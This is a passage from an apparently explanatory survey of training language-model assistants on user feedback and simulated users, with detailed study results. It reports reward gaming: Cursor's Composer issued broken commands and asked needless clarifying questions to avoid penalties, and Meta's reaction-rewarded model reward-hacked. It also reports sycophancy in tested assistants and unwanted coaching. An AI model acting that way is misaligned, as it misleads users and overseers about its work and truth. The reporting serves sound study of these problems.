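Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but only 3% when the user's objection is added to its context. The advantage is log(0.05), or about −3.0, so training makes the comma much less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 80% to 95%, its advantage is about +0.17, and training makes it slightly more likely. This method penalizes the part the user objected to, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct word.

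The technique is called self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger one. Here the teacher is the same model, except that it can also see the user's next message, and the policy learns to reply as if it had known what the user would say next. This avoids the main weakness of self-judging, because each round brings in information from outside the model. If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities hardly change and the policy learns almost nothing. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

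The team trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. The table gives the scores for two of the models. "Unfiltered" means the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and ArenaHard's hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered |
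|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IF-Eval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the changes were small, and the smaller model got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what the user meant, which small models do less well. Unlike in RLHI, the unfiltered data did little harm, but it didn't help much.

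One control tested whether the policy had improved just by imitating the replies in the data, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' reactions. These tests only compare each model with the same model before training, so they don't show whether the same effort spent on an AI judge's labels would have achieved more.

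### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues doubt that users' reactions make good training data. They studied conversations from WildChat and from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors mostly come to test models. Praise was a poor guide to the quality of a response in both datasets. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Many of the praised exchanges from Chatbot Arena were attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

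So they focused on complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that users had objected to, both with the objection and from scratch. A reward model scored the version written with the objection higher only 48% of the time, even when it was given the objection too, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request.

They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the objections improved the score in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, using them lowered the score in all four. The worst case was a Mistral model that scored 51.7 with rewrites from scratch and 31.8 with rewrites that used the objections. Liu and colleagues suggest that the feedback taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already states everything the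 user wants.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the measurement. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to revise 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. Each model revised every reply twice, with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Seeing the complaint raised the share of successful fixes from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

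Without feedback, the large model missed what was bothering the user in 30% of cases and the small model missed it in 74%, so the users' messages contained information the models couldn't work out for themselves. These figures are more informative than the improvement with feedback, because it is unsurprising that a model fixes a problem more often after someone has pointed it out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions, this time without seeing the complaint. In the cases that should have been easiest to judge, where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The rest were not all votes for the worse reply, since the judge could also declare a tie. A developer who relied on this judge would still have concluded that the feedback was useless or harmful.

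Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment on 2,000 replies that they had deliberately damaged. In one example they deleted the condition from a database command, so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. When only one of the large model's two revisions was correct, the judge again chose it only 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the small model's revisions. The team attributes this to a judge's tendency to miss the same faults it would fail to fix. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which a judge can rate highly without noticing that the error is still there.

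A serious weakness of the evidence from real conversations is that human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.24 on 63 real examples, compared with 0.81 on the damaged replies. The rise from 70% to 89% and the judge's 34% both depend on that check, so neither number is very reliable. The experiment also covered only revisions of single replies, and the researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training but have not tested this.

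Their criticism explains Liu and colleagues' 19% well, because a reward model that isn't given the user's objection can't account for what the user wanted. It doesn't explain the 48%, since the reward model was given the objection in that case. Most plausibly, users' complaints are informative about the reply they refer to, and problems start when developers generalize from them to other users. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are even partly right about the judges, many comparisons between human and machine feedback are biased against human feedback, because AI judges decided them.

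### One user's wish or everyone's

A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has given valid feedback, but the model shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to pick out the complaints that should apply to anyone who asks the same question. It kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions. About half of the feedback was therefore personal, which could explain much of what looks like noise.

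Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build this distinction into training. A language model splits each message into separate points and checks whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. A factual correction passes this test, so it changes the trained model's default behavior. A request for a kitchen analogy fails, because a good answer could do without one. It instead trains a separate component that reads each new answer and decides whether to suggest a refinement. Unrelated requests, such as a demand for a poem, have no effect on training. A correction about the law on boiler repairs would therefore reach every tenant, while "softer, he's family" would at most affect letters where there was some sign of a family tie.

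Self-distillation can instead adapt a model to one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and updated Qwen3-4B after each of the simulated user's reactions. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as a version given the user's preferences in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preferences.

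That is fast, but Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, and the simulated user had a fixed preference, expressed more consistently than real people express theirs. A model that adapts to its user this quickly will also adapt to one who wants something harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish good-faith feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's message, which would bring written rules back into a method designed to learn directly from people.

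### When thanks teach the wrong lesson

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, examined what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. A very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Every night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp repeated this with different judges and two kinds of task, in 127 runs that lasted up to a year.

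When the model was judged by the true outcome, its test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, its score reached about 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second week. Letting it also read the user's words did not prevent the decline, and five year-long runs done this way ended at an average score of 5.

Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. This worked tolerably while the simulated users spoke plainly, but once they behaved more like people, three of five runs collapsed after a single night. In one case, the model being trained had failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The separate model judged this a success, so the model being trained was trained on its own failure. One to three such polite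 goodbyes on the first night were enough to ruin a run.

A revised reader used a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result. This kept four of five runs close to the ideal for two weeks. But clear verdicts are rare, and these runs got about two lessons a day, compared with twenty from the true outcome. Nearly all their lessons were correct, yet their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

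In a second set of tasks, in customer service, the customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had never made. No reader of reactions could solve this problem. The reader understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. The customers' mistaken thanks don't explain the whole drop, since an agent that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, apparently because most of its lessons came from one easy type of task.

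All the users in this study were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the shoppers' behaviour himself. The models learned little in the shop beyond completing a purchase at all, which is a much cruder skill than writing well, so we can't infer much about a large assistant from the absolute numbers. But the point about what users can see should hold for models of any size. Our tenant can tell at once whether the letter sounds right but not whether it cites the right law, so if she thanks the assistant before posting it, her thanks are evidence only about the tone.

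### Why users say so little

The most useful feedback is a specific complaint, but people seldom bother to write one. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they deal with a chat assistant's mistakes. Many just ask again. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Others start a new chat, try a different assistant or finish the job themselves, so the developers don't learn what was wrong. Some of the less experienced users hadn't realised that they could correct the assistant.

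The researchers group the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up on explaining it again.
- **Verifiability.** Checking the reply takes too long, so the user accepts it after a glance.
- **Communication.** The user senses that something is off but can't put it into words, and the assistant doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness.** The user writes "try again" or "that's not right", which leaves the model guessing.

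This is a difficulty for the argument from tacit knowledge. If people's know-how is hard to put into words, their verbal corrections to an assistant will capture only some of it.

A better interface can draw more detailed feedback from users. The team built FeedbackGPT, a version of ChatGPT in which users can comment on a highlighted passage, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel where the model asks what they mean. Twenty people each used it for one writing task and the ordinary ChatGPT interface for another. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of their feedback was specific about what to change, up from 66%, and 58% referred to the goal of the task, up from 32%. Their messages were more than twice as long but not significantly clearer, and people were no more satisfied with the finished text. Nine of the twenty felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

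The participants came mostly from technology companies and universities, and nobody trained a model on what they wrote. Any benefit from richer feedback will probably come later and go to other people, so a user in a hurry has little reason to provide it.

### Training on live traffic

Meta has tried feedback from both users and hired annotators in a product that millions of people use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company can see whether a user replies within ten minutes, reacts with an emoji or leaves a comment, but the main reward came from the annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues found the users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using only two of them, the chance that a user carries on and the chance of a thumbs-up,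 to select examples for fine-tuning. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

Seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. This shows that hired raters can steer a model toward what keeps users talking, which isn't necessarily good for them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier Meta experiment that rewarded a model directly for predicted "Love" reactions. The strongest version received 28% more "Love" reactions but also showed visible reward hacking.

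Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone furthest in letting users train a model as they work. It began with a feature that suggests the next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the feature handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company trained it on which suggestions users accepted. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data science teaching site, the company extended the idea in March 2026 to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks from written instructions.

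*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its model on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of automatic tests, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the version being updated, whereas the academic studies use old ChatGPT logs.

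In a controlled comparison with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These improvements are modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is a good measure, because programmers can delete a bad edit without worrying about politeness or explaining what was wrong with it. There is usually no such measure for a letter to a landlord, because the assistant doesn't learn whether anyone sent it.

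Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first Cursor threw out any example in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed both problems by changing the reward.

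Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating real users than cheating a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done and will object. This is convincing for broken commands but less so for the clarifying questions, which users may well have taken for conscientiousness. The company noticed that habit through its own monitoring, when the model began editing less often.

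## Training against simulated users

Cursor can learn from its customers because it has so many of them. Most developers don't have that many, and few would want to try a half-trained model on the public. They can have another language model play the user instead. This user simulator can hold as many conversations as a training run needs, and no real user is harmed if the assistant behaves badly.

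A simulator also supplies the rest of the conversation, which most of the rewards described so far don't take into account. Judging each reply as soon as it appears favours the one that looks most finished. A tenant who asks for "a letter about the heating" gets a complete letter based on guesses about what she wants, and the judge never sees the next four messages, in which she corrects those guesses.

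In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks whose instructions fit in a single message, split the instructions into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. The models' performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, even though they ended up with the same information. They tended to guess at missing details, write a full answer too early and then keep building on it. Their best results fell only a little. Mostly they became less reliable, so the same model could do the same task well in one conversation and badly in the next. Training on single-reply rewards may contribute to this, since it gives models little practice at waiting for details, but the study doesn't prove this.

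### A conversation with a hidden goal

Training against a simulator starts with a goal, such as "get the boiler fixed by Friday without a family row", which the developers give to the simulator and hide from the assistant. The simulator opens with something much vaguer, such as "need a letter about the heating". The assistant replies, the simulator reads the reply and writes the user's next message, and this continues until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a length limit. A judge with access to the goal then scores the whole conversation. The training algorithm makes the assistant's replies in high-scoring conversations more probable, usually without changing the simulator.

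Hiding the user's goal from the assistant gives it a reason to ask. The judge needs to see the goal to assess whether the letter is what the user needed, as well as whether it is well written.

Suppose the assistant has four conversations that start from the same vague request. In two of them it writes a letter at once, guesses wrong, and scores 3 out of 10 after some repairs. In the other two it asks a question first, writes the right letter and scores 8, losing a little for the delay. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so under GRPO the first two conversations get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1. Training therefore makes the assistant more likely to ask the question. A judge who saw only the opening replies might well have preferred the finished letter to the question.

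However, a single score for the whole conversation applies to every reply in it, so a clumsy third reply is rewarded if the conversation ends well. Averaging over many conversations partly corrects this.

The simulator also determines which situations the assistant practises in. If the simulated user answers every question promptly and clearly, the assistant learns to deal with people who do the same.

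### CollabLLM

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards individual replies based on simulated continuations of the conversation. The program generates several continuations from a possible reply, each running a few turns with a simulated user. Each continuation is scored on how well the task turned out, plus an AI judge's score for how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for length. The reply's reward is the average of these totals. A clarifying question that looks unhelpful by itself can therefore get a high reward, and a long draft that leads to several rounds of correction gets a low one.

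In the simulated tests, CollabLLM performed an average of 18.5% better on the tasks than the baselines, and AI judges rated it 46.3% higher on interactivity. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant's help. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The time saved is probably the better evidence, since an assistant's attentiveness may raise its ratings but doesn't make people finish sooner.

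The simulated user in CollabLLM was a chat model instructed to behave like a person. This is still the usual approach because it is simple and needs no human data. The study shows that it can work, but leaves open how much better a more realistic simulated user would have worked.

### Changing only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports the most direct test of how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with the same algorithm, judges and scoring rubric, and changed only the simulated user.

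All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter chat model. The simplest was a role-player, told to act as a human user with a particular goal and to avoid being too detailed. Another opened with a message that a real person had sent to ChatGPT and improvised from there. A third had a randomly chosen personality in its instructions, such as "Be Impatient". For the last simulator, the team fine-tuned the model on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, to predict what people type next.

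The goals came from WildChat as well. A language model read each real conversation and summarised what the user was trying to achieve. The simulated conversations had at most five exchanges, which covers 91% of the real ones. Two AI judges, both open models, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores.

To find out whether this helped people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant picked a topic they knew something about and worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. At every turn, the participant chose the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it.

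The assistant trained against the simple role-player won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of these comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed no clear preference between the two. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8 points). It also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained against the role-player.

These margins are modest, since at 58% people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply in roughly two out of five comparisons. But only the simulated user differed in the training after the starting point, so the gap is good evidence that realistic simulated users make training more useful.

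The team also tested every version on WildBench, where the assistant writes the next reply in real WildChat conversations not used in training. Three AI models that had not been judges during training marked each reply against a checklist written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against untrained assistant, WildBench | Checklist items met | Win rate against untrained assistant, 283 people |
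|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% | – |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% | not tested |
| Role-player with a personality | 61.3% | 57.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% | 58.1% |

More realistic role-players produced better assistants, but none as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Participants compared that assistant only with the one trained with the weakest role-player. On WildBench, it won 63.9% of the time against that opponent but 58.5% against the assistant trained with a role-player that had personalities, so participants would probably have noticed a smaller advantage over an assistant trained with a better role-player.

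WildBench also suits the fine-tuned simulator, because both come from WildChat and so from the same kind of user. The people on Prolific had no such connection, so their smaller preference (58.1%, against 68.4% on WildBench) is more trustworthy. The tasks also differed, so the shared source can't explain the whole difference.

### What the assistants learned

Training with realistic simulated users helped mainly in open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met a larger share of checklist items than the one trained with the simple role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding.

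That is what one would expect if practice with users mainly teaches an assistant how to deal with users. Compared with the untrained assistant, the trained one improved most at being clear, specific and detailed, and at handling cultural matters neutrally. The accuracy of its numbers and the correctness of its code hardly changed. It also didn't get better at keeping to a required length or format, which is a little surprising, since users often complain about both.

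The participants' comments, which cover only writing, are consistent with this. People often described the assistant trained with realistic users as personal and aware of the context. They found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough and polished, but stiff, and said it overused bullet points. The untrained assistant was short and direct, which some people liked, though it could lose track of earlier details. When a task called for brevity, the more personal assistant sometimes lost because its replies were too long or too literary.

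Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained against. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judges gave the untrained assistant 68.5 with the simple role-player. Training against that role-player raised the score to 88.5, but real people didn't notice the improvement. The assistant trained this way scored only 73.0 with a new simulator, which was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with other models. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 with the new one, and it did at least as well with the role-players as the assistants that had trained against them.

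Suh and colleagues conclude that an assistant can learn the habits of one simulator without getting better at conversation. This is convincing, but it may not be the whole explanation. The assistant trained with the role-player also improved with the new simulator, from 61.1 to 73.0, yet people still didn't prefer it. They should have noticed a 12-point improvement with a realistic simulator it hadn't trained with. The same two judges supplied the reward in training and the scores in this test, so the assistant had probably learned what those judges score highly, in addition to the role-player's habits.

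Those AI judges rewarded the assistant in every condition, and no person rated a reply until training was over, so the experiment doesn't compare human judgments with machine ones. Training against the fine-tuned simulator was autonomous by the definition used here, but it relied on messages people had typed while trying to get something done. Those messages made the difference between a result people noticed and one they didn't. This supports the argument that users know things a model can't derive on its own, but it doesn't support paying people to compare replies.

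This experiment also partly supports Sutton's remark that there can't be synthetic data for other people's minds. Data from a model that only role-played a person was nearly worthless. But a model that had learned from real people was a usable stand-in, so the remark is too strong as a general rule.

Suh and colleagues' assistants were tiny by current standards. A model with 3 billion parameters has a lot to learn about conversation, while a leading assistant may already know most of it, or may be able to learn subtler things that a crude simulator can't teach. CollabLLM's assistant, which was larger, did please real people after training against a role-player. Its rewards also took into account the later effects of each reply and penalized replies that required more effort from the user. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Suh and colleagues' 50.6% therefore doesn't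 show that role-players never work, but a developer can't assume that training against one will help.

### Bigger actors are not better ones

The trouble with role-players does not seem to be a lack of ability. Suh and colleagues tried more capable role-players, newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both using the personalities. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time. Neither was a significant improvement on the 61.3% achieved with the older model.

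Among the fine-tuned simulators, larger ones produced better assistants. The assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator won 67.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator. Larger simulators predicted real users' messages better, so the assistant trained against a closer imitation of real people. Most of the benefit came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the difference between 7 and 14 billion was too small to be sure of. Still, even the smallest fine-tuned simulator seems to have been at least as useful for training as a role-playing model more than four times its size.

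A role-player starts as a chat assistant, and that training is the main reason it imitates users poorly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that developers train assistants to give exhaustive, well-structured replies without ambiguity or grammatical errors. Users, by contrast, phrase requests in their own ways, put in only part of the effort at each turn, and work out the details as they go. An assistant told to play a tenant will typically state the problem, the deadline and the desired tone in three tidy sentences, while a real tenant is more likely to write "boiler letter pls" and mention the deadline after seeing a draft.

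Role-players are also too predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, while a role-player cooperates because its training rewarded cooperation. Instructions to be brief or impatient help somewhat, as the results with personalities show, but they change a role-player's manner more easily than its underlying tendency to be helpful. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with simulated users on the same tasks and found differences including how engaged they were, how they gave feedback and how they used language.

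Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to produce the user's side of a conversation rather than the assistant's. They found that better assistants made worse simulators when prompted to play a user. When UserLM replaced a prompted assistant as the user in mathematics and coding conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. A developer who tests an assistant only against prompted assistants will therefore overestimate its performance, even on tasks with a correct answer.

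This need not conflict with the lack of any difference in mathematics and coding on WildBench. UserLM made the conversation harder for an assistant that was already trained, whereas Suh and colleagues asked whether practice with difficult users had made an assistant better at the work. An awkward user can stop a model from solving a problem it is able to solve, but practice with such users won't necessarily teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

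### Where an imitation of users runs out

A simulator trained on logs learns how people reacted to the assistants in those logs. WildChat's early conversations, for example, took place between April 2023 and May 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. As a new assistant trains, it begins to write replies that nobody in the logs received, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a person would respond. The assistant can then drift towards replies that the simulator responds to favourably, whether or not people would. Reward models have the same weakness on unfamiliar text.

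Suh and colleagues tested two assistants with the fine-tuned simulator. Both scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with a role-player fell much faster. Each time that assistant gave a reply that suited the user poorly, the user responded with a follow-up it had not practised on, which led to another poor reply. When a role-player simulated the user instead, the scores stayed about level because the role-player's tidy follow-ups never became harder.

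As remedies, Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that the simulator has less chance to drift from realistic behavior. Developers could also retrain the simulator as the assistant changes, have it flag uncertain predictions of what a person would do, or collect conversations from more kinds of work. Most of these remedies need a continuing supply of human data, though not necessarily ratings.

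Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, rely more on machines. They argue that a score alone is a poor way to teach a model to act like a person, because a 0.6 doesn't indicate that a simulated user was too polite. Instead, the simulator writes a reply, and an AI judge gives it a score and a written critique. The simulator then tries again with the critique in its prompt. GRPO trains the simulator on both attempts together, so it gradually learns to reply as if the critique were already in its prompt.

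Training on scores and written comments raised the average score of DITTO, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.533 to 0.726 on ten tests of humanlike behaviour. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 0.663. Training on scores alone reached 0.678, so the written comments accounted for the smaller part of the gain. On a test of user simulation that draws on Naous and colleagues' work, DITTO scored 0.930, compared with 0.863 for training on scores alone and 0.575 for GPT-5.4. This is further evidence that a model can be a good assistant without being good at imitating users.

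Sun and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their model worse at keeping secrets in role-plays, and that the written critiques helped prevent this. The skill matters in training because a simulated tenant who reveals everything in her first message leaves the assistant with nothing to ask. A weakness of the method is that an AI judge decides what counts as human, so the simulator could learn to imitate the judge's idea of a person. High scores for resemblance don't rule this out, so one would have to train an assistant against the simulator and see whether people preferred the result, as Suh and colleagues did.

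A more basic problem is that all of these training loops treat the user's hidden goal as fixed. A real tenant may discover what she wants only when she sees it written down. She reads a firm but fair letter, imagines her uncle opening it, and decides to ring him instead. A simulator instructed to obtain a letter won't do that. It can usefully teach an assistant to draw out a wish that already exists, but it gives much less practice at helping someone make up their mind. Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't fully solve this if the goal still comes from a summary of the finished conversation, because the summary records the goal the user ended up with.

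### humans&

The start-up humans& has made simulated people central to its approach. In *On joining humans&* (January 2026), an employee explains the reasoning. The employee argues that preferences after a single chat turn and time spent on a service are short-sighted measures that a model can easily exploit. The employee wants developers to ask whether an assistant helps people reach their stated goals, whether they still feel good about it days later, and whether it helps them form meaningful connections with others, but accepts that these are much harder to optimise.

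Rewarding the assistant for what happens after the chat goes further than scoring the whole conversation. Developers would have to wait for real outcomes, as Silver and Sutton propose, or simulate that part of the person's life too. Simulation is quicker, but the model then has to predict how other people in the user's life would act, such as a tenant's uncle, as well as the user.

Early on, Johnivan, in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, called the company's approach novel but found it hard to picture how it would differ from existing products without one to look at. In October 2026 the company presented Persimmon, a model that simulates a person, and Ampersand, an assistant trained against it.

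The company measured Ampersand's outcomes on simulated users. Such results can show that the training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence that people are better off. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, an assistant gained 20 points with its own simulated user, while real people saw no difference. Persimmon may imitate people far better than a small role-playing model does, and if its imitation is good enough, the results would be meaningful. Finding out would require giving Ampersand and an otherwise identical assistant to real people, and asking them again some days later.

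humans& acknowledges faults in the assistant, including coaching that users didn't want. A reward for how people fare later could plausibly encourage this. If simulated people tend to do better after advice, the assistant learns to advise, and a simulated person who patiently accepts the advice gives it no reason to stop. The tenant who asked for a letter gets a gentle talk about boundaries with relatives. She can close the window, but unless Persimmon has learned to do the same, Ampersand will not have met anyone who does.

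## What happens when approval is the reward

Unwanted coaching is easy to notice, but the opposite fault, sycophancy, is harder to catch because users usually enjoy it. Suppose the tenant believes that the law gives her landlord 24 hours to repair a boiler, and she asks for a letter that quotes the rule. If she is wrong, a good assistant tells her before she sends anything, while a sycophantic one writes a polished letter that repeats her mistake.

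The strongest argument against human-centred training is that it encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People reward replies that please or convince them. A policy trained on their approval therefore learns to please and convince them, which it can do with inaccurate replies as well as accurate ones.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

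The bias in the ratings can be very small. Suppose 20% of a model's replies to prompts like the tenant's flatter the user, and the flattering replies are otherwise exactly as good as the honest ones. Raters who compare one of each choose the flattering reply 57% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to those choices gives flattery a bonus of 0.3. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of each flattering reply by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20.1:

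share of flattering replies = (0.2 × 20.1) / (0.2 × 20.1 + 0.8) ≈ 83%

If raters prefer the flattering reply 57% of the time, the trained model flatters 83% of the time. Setting the penalty weight β to 1 would limit the rise to about 25%, but a penalty that strong would also keep the model from learning much of what raters rightly reward. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. If one reply in a thousand was flattering, the same reward bonus with β at 0.1 would raise the share to about 2%.

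Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when a policy is trained only lightly to maximise the reward, it agrees with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, the highest-scoring replies matter most, so a few corrections with very high rewards can reverse the trend. Even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not favour it on average, because a few agreeing replies that raters almost never choose can pull the average down.

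The same mathematics suggests a remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would bring the share of flattering replies back to 20% without changing the rest of the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient penalty gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF, but they didn't train a model with it. Developers would need a program that reliably detects such endorsements, which is hard because people often imply a belief without stating it. The policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

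### Whether people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found a bonus of nearly this size in real data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features, and it was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The strongest features changed a reply's chance of winning by about six percentage points, a bonus of roughly 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The crowdworkers rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement with the user.

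The 2023 paper "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. All five models are long out of date, but the study gave the field its standard tests for sycophancy and its usual explanation of it.

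Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, each paired with a sycophantic reply that persuasively endorsed it and other replies that corrected it. The reward model had been trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic replies would presumably score lower.

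Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in publicly available reward models. For each prompt from a user with a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Training on a reward like this should therefore make an assistant more honest about some mistakes and more sycophantic about others.

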